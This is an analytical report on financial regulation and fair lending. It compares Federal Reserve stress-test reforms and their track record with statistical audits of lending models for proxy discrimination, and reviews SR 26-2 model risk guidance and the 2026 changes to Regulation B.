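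In December 2024, the Fed said it would change its stress tests, partly because of developments in administrative law. Banking groups sued soon afterwards, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. They argued that the Fed should publish its scenarios in draft and consider public comments before using them. In October 2025, the Fed proposed doing this for both its models and its scenarios, and published them for comment.

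The final rules of September 2026 make this consultation annual, covering the scenarios and any material changes to the models. The two-year averaging of results starts only in 2028, as 鲍 reported, so that it includes only results from models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects these changes to roughly halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements without much effect on their overall level.

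Arithmetic supports that estimate. Each new result in a two-year average replaces the result from two years earlier, so the average changes by half the difference between them. If results vary independently around a stable level, these changes are typically half as large as those between single years.

Averaging can also raise a requirement. In the 2025 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points, but the Federal Reserve (2025) calculated that averaging with 2024 would have made the fall 2.3 points. It attributed part of the small fall in 2025 to "unintended volatility" in its models. Averaging reduces the effect of such an error in the first year but carries half of it into the second.

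Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues that public feedback lets the Fed correct deficiencies in its models and makes them fairer (regreport.info, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Bank trade groups say openness will make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital. The five requests that the Fed rejected in 2020 support their case, because the banks that made them had never seen the details of the models they were challenging.

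Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. He had already warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that disclosure would make the test "weaker and less credible". He expected the Fed to make less cautious modelling choices and banks to game the test, which would then give "illusory comfort". A bank that knows which assets the models treat as safe can improve its result by buying more of them, even if they are risky.

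Barr also objects that public comment slows the test down. The Fed froze buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models first. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the freeze left buffers at outdated levels and that the Fed should have used the 2026 results.

The freeze shows that consultation can delay a test's effects. It is weaker evidence that banks now hold too little capital. Their combined capital ratio fell slightly less in the 2026 test than in the 2025 test, so using the new results would probably not have raised requirements overall. Some banks might still have needed larger buffers.

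Governor Lisa Cook shared Barr's concern about gaming and supported the freeze because banks that see proposed scenarios early could adjust their balance sheets, according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. After the comment period, the Fed made the 2026 market shock milder for some mortgage-backed securities and commodities. The change alone doesn't show whether banks pointed out real mistakes or lobbied for an easier test. Traders Union's *U.S. lawmakers urge Fed to rescind bank stress test changes* reported that Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters, two senior Democrats in Congress, objected that the Fed was letting banks influence the questions and giving them the answer key.

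Barr has also proposed separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, likewise wants supervisors to use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less to gain from gaming the test, but a bad result would have less automatic effect.

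### Publishing a proxy audit

Proxy auditors have a strong reason to publish their methods, because they still make basic errors. For example, a faulty uncertainty formula cleared every car insurer in the Illinois data. If a regulator had used that formula in secret, neither the insurers nor their customers could have found the mistake. But lenders can usually afford more statisticians than borrowers, so public comments on a test might mostly change it in the lenders' favour.

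A lender can also train its model to pass a published test. Suppose a regulator announces that age may explain no more than 25 percent of the variance of a lender's scores. The invented lender has a UF of 0.32 and would fail. It could pass by adding a random number with a variance of 2 to each score:

2.25 / (7 + 2) = 0.25

The average gap between older and younger applicants would stay the same. The only real change would be less accurate predictions of repayment by the lender.

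PD is harder to manipulate in this way. The random numbers move the scores further from every admissible score, so PD would rise from 0.051 to 0.26 in population B. It would also rise from zero to 0.22 in population A, but because of the random numbers, not proxy reliance. An auditor would have to examine the model to find the reason for such a jump.

Training for a test does no harm if the only way to pass is to treat people better. A lender that lowers its PD on new applicants by switching to the discrimination-free score has done what the regulator wanted. Bank supervisors have a harder job, because their models predict losses in a recession that hasn't happened, and a bank can exploit the models' errors for years before anybody notices. An auditor can check a lender's model against actual repayments if the records are sound.

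A regulator should publish the method and the pass mark but keep the test applicants' records secret and replace them every year. If a lender knew which records the regulator would use, it could adjust its model until those records passed, without improving it for anyone else. It could also recognise the test applicants and score them by a different rule, much as Slack and colleagues' classifier did with artificial queries. The Fed is less able to keep its test data secret because it tests each bank's own portfolio, which the bank already knows.

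Auditors should be more cautious about copying the two-year average. If a lender had a PD of zero last year and introduces a model with a PD of 0.051 this year, the average is about 0.026, but this year's applicants experience the full harm of the 0.051 model. An auditor who wants a less noisy estimate should collect more records on the current model.

Annual consultation would also be slow for lenders that retrain their models every few months. The Fed's proposed rule committed it to answering substantive comments before materially changing its models, according to *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests*. A regulator of lenders could similarly consult on the definition of proxy reliance and the pass mark, which should rarely change. Between consultations, auditors would be free to try new ways of detecting proxy reliance.

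## How well stress tests and proxy audits detect what they look for

Supervisors have tied capital requirements to stress tests for more than twenty years, so the tests have a long track record, and they have missed some major problems. Proxy audits have almost no track record, and researchers check them mainly on artificial data in which they have planted a proxy.

### Institutions that passed and then failed

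Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which own or guarantee much of America's mortgage debt, passed their supervisor's stress test in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008, just over two months after the last of those quarters ended, the government took them over as insolvent. They eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), found fault with both the model and the scenario. The supervisor had estimated its model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times the forecast. The scenario assumed that house prices would fall 11 percent, but they fell 18 percent. It also assumed that prices would rise for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default.

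Frame and colleagues then reran the test on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the two companies' business, to see how much each fault mattered.

| Version of the test | When it would have shown too little capital |
|---|---|
| As the supervisor ran it | Not before the companies failed |
| Model updated every quarter, with credit scores and loan documentation added | About a year before they failed |
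| Updated model and the actual fall in house prices | End of 2006 |

A better model would therefore have given a year's warning even with the mild scenario. The supervisor may have neglected the model partly because the law required it to publish the whole model, which made changes cumbersome. The Fed now has to manage this drawback of disclosure too.

On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) quote the IMF's report in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* and conclude that such tests give poor early warning in calm times. They think the tests work better during a crisis, when supervisors already know where the losses are coming from.

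*Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) bears on whether supervisors could have written harsher scenarios with what they knew at the time. For each of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, Alfaro and Drehmann fitted a simple model of economic growth to the data available beforehand and used the model's worst past forecasting error as the stress scenario. They then compared the simulated fall in growth with the real one.

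| Crises | Number | Real fall worse than the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007–08 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of high growth | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of low growth | 14 | 36% |

Scenarios drawn from past data were too mild mostly when the economy had been doing well, which is when a warning would have been most useful. The figures are for a deliberately simple model, not the tests that central banks ran.

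Alfaro and Drehmann also found a problem that harsher scenarios would not solve. Most stress tests assume that a weak economy causes bank losses, but only just over half of the crises followed weak economic conditions. Many of the others may have started elsewhere, for example in foreign assets or in a run on the banks.

### The American failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever taking the Fed's stress test. According to Fortune (2023), its average assets reached $100 billion only at the end of 2021, and the Fed gives banks that cross that threshold two to three years of practice runs before the actual test.

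An earlier test might not have helped, because the scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling interest rates, except in 2013 and 2015 (CU Times (2023)). In 2022, interest rates instead rose steeply and bonds lost value. The Federal Reserve's review found that weak management, a concentrated business and a reliance on uninsured deposits had left the bank acutely exposed to rising rates and a slowdown in the technology sector. The Fed's inspector general concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the risk from rising rates (Federal Reserve OIG (2023)).

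Even a scenario with rising rates might have missed the problem because of how the test measures losses. Accounting rules let a bank ignore falls in the price of bonds that it intends to hold until they mature, so those losses do not lower its capital ratio. At the end of 2021, Silicon Valley Bank had a tier 1 capital ratio of 14.9 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the 33 banks in the 2022 test, according to an opinion article in Mises Wire. But 59 percent of its assets were bonds. If bond prices fall 4 percent for every point that yields rise, a three-point rise would cost a bank with that many bonds about 7 percent of its assets (0.59 × 12), enough to wipe out most of a typical bank's equity. The bank would have to recognize the loss if depositors left and it had to sell the bonds.

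The Fed released its 2023 results in June, after Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic had failed. All 23 banks passed, and the NZ Herald reported that one analyst said Silicon Valley Bank would have passed too. Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* (2023) pointed out that the scenario had again assumed falling interest rates, although the Fed had published it in February, before any of the three banks failed.

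These failures are weak evidence about the Fed's loss models, which were never run on Silicon Valley Bank's portfolio, but stronger evidence against relying on one kind of recession and one measure of capital. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, by Viral Acharya, Robert Engle and Diane Pierret, also criticizes the capital measure. It found that the tests' projected losses compared well with banks' later losses, but that the tests required too little capital. It attributes the shortfall to the regulatory risk weights, which determine how much capital banks must hold against each type of asset.

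### Backtesting the European tests

A list of failures shows that stress tests can miss, but not how accurate they usually are. The obvious check would be to compare projected losses with actual ones, but the adverse scenario almost never happens. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, found a way around this for the 2014 test of 123 banks:

1. They used the losses that banks had projected under the baseline and adverse scenarios to estimate how strongly each bank's losses respond to the economy.
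2. They put the growth, inflation and unemployment that actually followed into those estimates, and compared the predicted losses with the provisions that banks reported.

Their equation for a bank's loss rate ℓ in a given country is

log(ℓ / (1 − ℓ)) = α + β · θ · y + error

where y is an index of economic conditions, β is the bank's sensitivity to them, θ is the country's, and α is the bank's usual level of losses.

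The predictions explained 43 percent of the variation in how far banks' losses departed from the baseline in 2014, and 21 percent in 2015. On average, they were neither too high nor too low. The 2011 test did much worse. Its baseline was too optimistic, and the estimated sensitivities explained little of how far losses departed from it.

This method also distinguishes biased scenarios from biased models. Philippon and colleagues found no sign that countries with weak banks had received gentler scenarios. But banks in those countries, notably Italy, lost more than their projections implied, so the bias was in the estimated losses.

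The good result for 2014 applies to fairly ordinary years. Growth was 0.24 percentage points higher than in the baseline and the unemployment rate was 0.48 points lower, so the result doesn't show how well the banks' models would have predicted losses in a deep recession. A good result in one test also doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. Niepmann and Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 tests in *Modeling Your Stress Away* and found that banks had changed their models in ways that smoothed the results. The new models reduced losses most for the banks whose losses would have risen most under the old models.

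### Planting a proxy of known strength

Because the amount of proxy reliance in a real lender's model is unknown, a researcher can test an audit on artificial applicants, choosing how strongly the protected attribute affects repayment and measuring how often the audit detects the effect. For the invented lender, suppose the noise in repayment has a standard deviation of 5 and the auditor has records for 1,000 applicants. The auditor regresses repayment on income, savings and age, and flags the lender if the coefficient on age is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

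| Planted effect of age on repayment | Share of audits that flag the lender |
|---|---|
| 0 (population A) | 5% |
| 0.25 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 (population B) | over 99% |

The top row gives the false alarm rate, and the other rows show how quickly misses become rare as the effect grows. With only 1,000 records, this audit would miss an effect a quarter as strong as population B's about 75% of the time.

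Published validations rarely report error rates like these. Sharma planted three shapes of input in artificial data and reported the average test statistic for each, but not how often the test was right. At about twice the strength the test requires, the average exceeded the threshold of 0.826 for all three shapes, ranging from 0.85 to 0.89.

For an input that reveals the group at one rare value, the test's error rates follow from its design. About 100 of the 10,000 records have that value. Because the test compares the threshold with a cautious lower limit for the share of group members, it would flag an input of exactly the required strength only about 5 percent of the time, and one about twice as strong roughly 80 percent of the time. It would almost never flag an input unrelated to the group. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an input does not reveal the group at a rare value.

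Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, planted an effect in 5,000 artificial insurance customers. Women cost 120 more than men, and 320 more between the ages of 20 and 40. Women make up 45 percent of all customers but 80 percent of smokers. The correct answer follows from these figures. An insurer that ignores gender overcharges smokers over 40 by

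120 × (0.80 − 0.45) = 42

and smokers aged 20 to 40 by 320 × 0.35 = 112. When Zhang and colleagues gave their method accurate data on gender, it recovered the true costs for men and women closely.

Planting a problem can also show whether a measure increases as the problem gets worse, as the proxy effects did in Abootalebi and colleagues' dependence stress test.

Such checks share a weakness because the researcher decides how the synthetic data is generated. In the table above, age affects repayment linearly and the auditor has every input the lender used. With a real lender, both conditions may fail. Passing a synthetic check is a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real lender's data.

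### When the protected attribute is a guess

Banks know what loans they hold, but auditors often have to estimate applicants' race. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with census figures on how many people with a given surname belong to each group, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to a group, and members of that group are four times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds of 40 to 60 by four gives 160 to 60, or a 73 percent probability that the applicant belongs to the group. The method assumes that members of a group are equally likely to live in the area whatever their surname. A later version also uses first names.

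A formula shows how far these probabilities blur the differences between groups. Let μ1 be the average estimate for true members of the group and μ0 the average for everyone else. In a set of applicants whose true share of members is p, Sharma shows that the average estimate will be

p · μ1 + (1 − p) · μ0

Take a group that makes up 20 percent of applicants, with μ1 = 0.6 and μ0 = 0.1. The estimates are right on average, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, but not for particular sets of applicants:

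| True share of members | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 50% |

Every estimate lies halfway between the truth and the base rate of 20 percent, because μ1 − μ0 is 0.5. Measured gaps in outcomes are also half their true size. If the lender's approval rate is 10 percentage points lower for members than for non-members, an auditor who weights applicants by these probabilities will find a gap of 5 points.

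To correct the estimated share, the auditor subtracts μ0 and divides by μ1 − μ0. Measuring these two averages requires some applicants whose group is known, and dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error. Like the lowered threshold in Sharma's test, this correction can fail if the lender itself uses addresses. Applicants who live where most people belong to the group get high probabilities whether or not they belong to it themselves. If the lender marks down those neighbourhoods, the estimated gap could even be too large.

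Error in the protected attribute can distort an audit for proxy reliance more than an audit for disparity. Suppose the auditor of the invented lender in population B has only a rough estimate of age, equal to the true age plus an independent error with the same variance as age. In a regression of repayment on income, savings and estimated age, the coefficient on age falls from 1 to 0.39. The auditor then concludes that only 0.23 of income's coefficient stands in for age, when the true figure is 0.6. The distortion is this large because income accounts for part of the variation in age, and the error is large relative to the variation that remains.

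Zhang and colleagues propose a way to correct purely random errors, such as those in the survey method randomised response. Each person reports their true group with a known probability π and a false one otherwise, so averages can be recovered even though no single answer can be trusted. An independent organisation holds these answers, and the insurer sends it customers' other details and claims. With two groups and π = 0.9, each record has a weight of 1.125 in the model for the reported group and −0.125 in the model for the other, which cancels the errors on average. At π = 0.7, the weights are 1.75 and −0.75, and the estimates become much noisier.

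The auditor may have to guess π as well. For two groups of equal size, a wrong guess has these effects:

| True accuracy of the answers | Assumed accuracy | Estimated difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 14% too large |
| 90% | 95% | 11% too small |
| 70% | 63% | 54% too large |
| 70% | 77% | 26% too small |

Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their experiments and suggest leaning towards a high value of π. This advice is reasonable for an insurer that wants stable prices, but an auditor who followed it would understate proxy reliance and might wrongly clear an insurer. When Zhang and colleagues estimated π from a real health insurance dataset of 1,338 people, their method's estimates were too low at all three noise levels they tried.

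None of this applies straightforwardly when race is estimated from surname and address, because the errors in those estimates depend on where people live and so are related to many of a lender's inputs. Asking a sample of applicants their race would be better, if those who answer resemble those who don't.

### Missing and mislabelled outcomes

Banks eventually record their losses on the loans they made. A lender's repayment records leave out the applicants it refused, and some of the recorded outcomes may be wrong.

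Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, measured how much such gaps could change a fairness finding. They looked at 14 datasets that researchers commonly use, and judged that all of them had at least one of three problems:

- The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as when a company uses performance reviews to measure the quality of its staff.
- The data leave out part of the population, such as refused applicants.
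- The organisation's other decisions affect the outcome. A bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default, and the defaults then seem to justify its lending model.

About 60 percent of the datasets had all three. Fawkes and colleagues set a limit on how much of the data could be wrong or missing, then computed the largest unfairness consistent with the data that remained. They trained one model on American census records to satisfy equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. With up to 5 percent of outcomes wrong and 5 percent of people missing, the true difference in error rates could have been as large as mathematically possible.

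A few wrong records can greatly change the measured approval rate among defaulters. Suppose a lender gave every applicant a loan in a trial, and 50 of the 1,000 young applicants were recorded as defaulting. The model would have approved 10 of those 50, or 20 percent. The true rate would be 100 percent if the 40 it would have refused had actually repaid, and zero if the 10 it would have approved had repaid instead. The first error affects 4 percent of the young applicants' records, and the second affects 1 percent.

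These are worst cases that random errors would rarely produce, but they show that an auditor has to know something about how the errors arose before relying on the result. Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

Measures that ignore outcomes held up best, and a comparison of approval rates was the most robust of these. Measures that compare how often the model's predictions come true were the most fragile. Fawkes and colleagues did not test UF or PD, but PD is probably the more fragile of the two because only PD depends on repayment records.

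Refused applicants create the widest uncertainty. Suppose a lender approves half of its young applicants, and 90 percent of them repay. The repayment rate for all young applicants could be anywhere from 45 percent, if none of the others would have repaid, to 95 percent, if all of them would have. The lender could narrow this range by approving a random 200 of the young applicants it would normally refuse. If 70 percent of the 200 repaid, the estimate for all young applicants would be 80 percent, give or take about 3 points. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, but no statistical correction provides the same information.

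### What happens after a wrong answer

When a bank fails soon after passing a stress test, the failure is visible, and economists can work out whether the scenario or the model was at fault. This evidence is incomplete because a crisis tests the forecast under only one set of conditions. Also, a bank that raises capital after a bad result may survive because of the test, so its survival doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

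If an auditor wrongly clears a lender, nothing comparable happens. The applicants who lose points to proxy reliance never find out. Later data can be used to check part of the auditor's work, such as the estimate of how repayment varies with age among approved borrowers with the same income and savings. But the data cannot show whether the auditor used the right definition of a proxy, and will not correct an attribute the auditor guessed wrongly.

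Regulators could make up for some of this by testing the auditors. They could build 40 models, plant proxies of known strength in 20 of them, and send all 40 to auditors without saying which contain the proxies. An auditor who flagged 18 of the 20 models with planted proxies and 3 of the 20 clean ones would have a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 15 percent, although both figures would be rough with so few models. Regulators should repeat the exercise with imputed attributes and with the outcomes of refused applicants removed, because most auditors will have to work under those conditions.

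## Model risk rules and discrimination law

An auditor who finds proxy reliance needs someone with the authority to change the model. Large American banks already have a process for checking and correcting their models, called model risk management, and a proxy audit would fit into it fairly easily. But that process exists to protect the bank. Discrimination law determines whether anyone must act to protect the applicant, and the American rules on credit discrimination changed in July 2026.

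### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known by the Fed's reference number, SR 11-7. It detailed how to validate a model, how to separate validators from developers, and what a bank's board should do. Examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

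The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. It is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgment. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

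The agencies now define a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The complexity requirement is new and could lead banks to drop simple scorecards from their lists of models. That would be a mistake for auditing purposes, because simple models can rely on proxies too, as the smoking example showed.

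The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to read loan applications must rely on its general risk controls instead. The guidance does apply to other AI models, including most machine learning models that score borrowers.

The guidance is not binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) puts this slightly more narrowly, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

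On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, along with an appendix on safety and compliance issues. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces no replacement specific to credit scoring, and SR 26-2 doesn't mention discrimination or fair lending. The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". As of 9 July, the request was still planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

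The agencies' definition of model risk is a bigger problem for proxy audits. They define it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 had referred to adverse consequences in general. Suppose the invented lender in population B overcharges people with low incomes because low income suggests youth. Its forecasts are as accurate as its inputs allow, and it loses no money. The overcharge counts as model risk only if it could lead to a lawsuit or a fine.

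CRA describes other countries' approaches as increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's five principles took effect in May 2024. They cover how banks identify and rank their models, govern, develop and independently validate them, and limit the damage when they fail. The principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. In Canada, the banking supervisor's guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Both sets of rules set out much the same cycle of checks as the American guidance, and both focus mainly on the firm's soundness.

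### Where a proxy audit would fit

A bank that follows SR 26-2 takes each model through roughly the steps below. A proxy audit would add something at each one.

1. The bank lists the model in an inventory. The entry would also record which inputs might reveal a protected attribute, and whether the bank knows that attribute or has to estimate it.
2. The bank decides how material the model is, based on its exposure (how much business depends on it) and its purpose. It would also count the people whose applications the model decides.
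3. The developers test the model as they build it. They would search for revealing inputs and combinations of inputs at this stage, when changes are cheap.
4. Validators examine the design, data and assumptions, normally before the bank first uses the model. They would regress past repayment on the inputs and the protected attribute, then calculate each input's proxy effect and PD, the score's distance from the nearest one free of proxy reliance.
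5. The bank compares the model's forecasts with what happened. It would do this separately for each group.
6. The bank monitors the model as its customers and products change. It would repeat the audit after every retraining.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the cheapest place to start, because banks do most of the work already. In population B, the lender's score is right on average for every combination of income and savings, so an ordinary comparison finds nothing wrong. But when the bank splits the same records by age, borrowers one standard deviation older than average turn out to repay 0.64 points better than the score predicts:

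2.14 − 1.5 = 0.64

The gap is zero in population A. A nonzero gap justifies investigation but doesn't prove proxy reliance, since a badly fitted model can also misjudge one group. The bank would also have to account for the applicants it refused.

An auditor who chooses models by materiality can easily choose the wrong ones. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in loans uses a model for a trial of $1,000 loans, and lends $50 million. That is 0.1 percent of its lending, so the bank could reasonably treat the model as immaterial and only monitor it, even though it has used the model to decide applications from at least 50,000 people.

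Vendors' models are harder to check because the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret, but the agencies still expect the bank to validate these models. Secret inputs hinder a proxy audit more than secret code does. A bank that knows the inputs, the scores, and its customers' repayment and protected attributes can calculate PD without seeing the formula. If the vendor adds data that the bank never sees, the bank can measure only disparity.

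The agencies also want banks to assess their models together, because several may share the same data or assumptions. For example, if a bank uses one vendor's score both to approve a loan and to set its interest rate, a proxy for a protected attribute in that score can harm the same applicant in both decisions.

If the validators found that 0.6 of income's coefficient stands in for age, they would report this to the managers who own the model, who can adjust it, restrict its use or have it rebuilt. The agencies want models to face "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. SR 11-7 supported this with detailed expectations about reporting lines and pay. Under SR 26-2, the rigour of the review matters more than how the bank organises it.

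That flexibility is sensible when a bad forecast is costing the bank money, because everybody wants to fix it. But fixing proxy reliance makes the forecasts slightly worse, so a validator who works for the head of lending may meet resistance. A bank that is serious about proxy audits should therefore keep the old separation. Its compliance lawyers would have to decide whether any proxy reliance the audit finds breaks the law. If they decide it doesn't, nobody inside or outside the bank has to act on the finding.

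### Removing an input or adjusting it

Lenders typically remove an input that they identify as a proxy. For the invented lender, deleting income increased proxy reliance because savings took its place. Sharma proposes adjusting the input instead, for example by trimming the length of a person's credit history. If a lender records every history longer than ten years as ten years, the input no longer distinguishes a 45-year-old from a 70-year-old, but it still identifies people who are new to credit.

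For cases with no obvious place to trim, Sharma trains a second model, the adjuster. It takes an applicant's other inputs, o, which have all passed the proxy test, and calculates a correction g(o) to the flagged input x:

adjusted input = x + g(o)

Training the adjuster minimizes both the highest share of protected-group members in any region of the adjusted input and the size of the corrections. The developer sets the balance between the two. The lending model then uses the adjusted input alongside its other inputs. Only this training requires the protected attribute, so the lender doesn't need it when someone applies.

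On artificial data, all three flagged inputs passed the test after adjustment. When the input was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy the lender would have lost by removing it. For weak predictors, the figure ranged from 39 to 137 percent, which mostly reflects noise because there was so little accuracy to lose.

Sharma also tested the method on 2018 Californian census records, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The lowest education levels revealed membership in the census category "some other race alone". The table gives the highest share of that group in any region of the education input, and how much the input improves AUROC, a measure of how well the model ranks people.

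| Education input | Highest share of the group | Improvement over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Blurred with random noise | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjuster clearly does better than noise. But education counted as a proxy only because Sharma required much weaker evidence here, a Bayes factor of 3 instead of the 19 used on the artificial data. At 19, the threshold for this group would have been 0.72, and education would have passed without adjustment.

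There is a more basic difficulty. The correction depends only on inputs that the lending model also has, so the lending model can learn to undo it. The invented lender could correct income by subtracting twice an applicant's savings. The adjusted input, X1 − 2·X2, has no correlation with age, since 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0, and no region of it reveals anything about age. When the lender refits its model, it gets

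2·(X1 − 2·X2) + 5·X2 = 2·X1 + X2

The flagged input is now clean, but every applicant has the same score as before and proxy reliance hasn't changed. Sharma's own lending models, each built from 100 small decision trees, probably couldn't undo the corrections completely, but partly undoing them may account for some of the accuracy the models kept. Sharma doesn't claim that an adjusted input complies with discrimination law generally.

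The table compares the lender's options in population B. UF is the share of the score's variance that age explains.

| | UF | PD | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | 0.32 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Delete income and refit | 0.09 | 0.064 | 3 |
| Adjust income and refit | 0.32 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Lower income's coefficient to 1.4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 |

Changing the coefficient is the only option that removes proxy reliance, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. It requires repayment records and data on the protected attribute. A lender without them would do better to trim an input than to add a correction, because a flexible model can reverse a correction but cannot recover the information that trimming discards.

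### American credit law after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or who have used their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. For almost fifty years the rules recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to if a neutral practice hurt a protected group disproportionately, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't meet as well.

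President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact. The CFPB then removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The bureau's position, stated in its *12 CFR Part 1002*, is that there is no disparate impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

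Under the new official commentary to Regulation B, neutral criteria can still break the law, but only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, quotes this commentary.

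PD is relevant to whether the criteria work as proxies, but no measure in a proxy audit shows what the lender intended. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has held since 1979 that intent means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the new commentary the same way, a lender that keeps an input because it predicts repayment would lack the intent needed for liability, however high the input's PD.

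An audit might still become evidence against the lender. A lender that learns that an input works mainly by revealing race, and then gives that input more weight, will find it harder to deny that it intended to discriminate. Regulation B shields some self-tests from use in court, but it does not shield a statistical analysis of existing loan files, such as a PD audit. Cautious lawyers may well advise lenders not to commission one.

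American lenders may use age openly in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. The lender in population B could therefore have included age in its score, where it would have helped older applicants. Race and sex have no such exception, so the legal points here matter most for attributes like those.

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the last written argument is due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending tests and expect less demand for them, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. That suggests the effects test was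 a major reason lenders bought fair-lending tests. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Auditors may also have less data. On 1 May 2026, the CFPB cut back separate reporting requirements for small-business loans. Lenders will not have to report prices, reasons for refusal, or detailed categories of race and ethnicity.

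### Legal ratios, UF and PD

Disparate impact remains part of American law outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act. That act covers mortgages and home improvement loans but doesn't prohibit discrimination by age. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the department can't overturn the court's decision.

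Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, describe the three stages of a typical case. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice led to a disparity, the defendant offers a business justification, and the plaintiff may then show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. UF and PD help with different questions:

| Legal question | Evidence that bears on it |
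|---|---|
| Did a neutral practice disadvantage a group? | UF, or a comparison of approval rates |
| Does the practice serve a business need? | Accuracy, and the direct effect of each input |
| Would a less discriminatory alternative do as well? | UF and accuracy of the alternative |
| Do neutral criteria work as proxies? | PD and the proxy effect of each input |
| Did the lender intend them to? | Internal documents and decisions |

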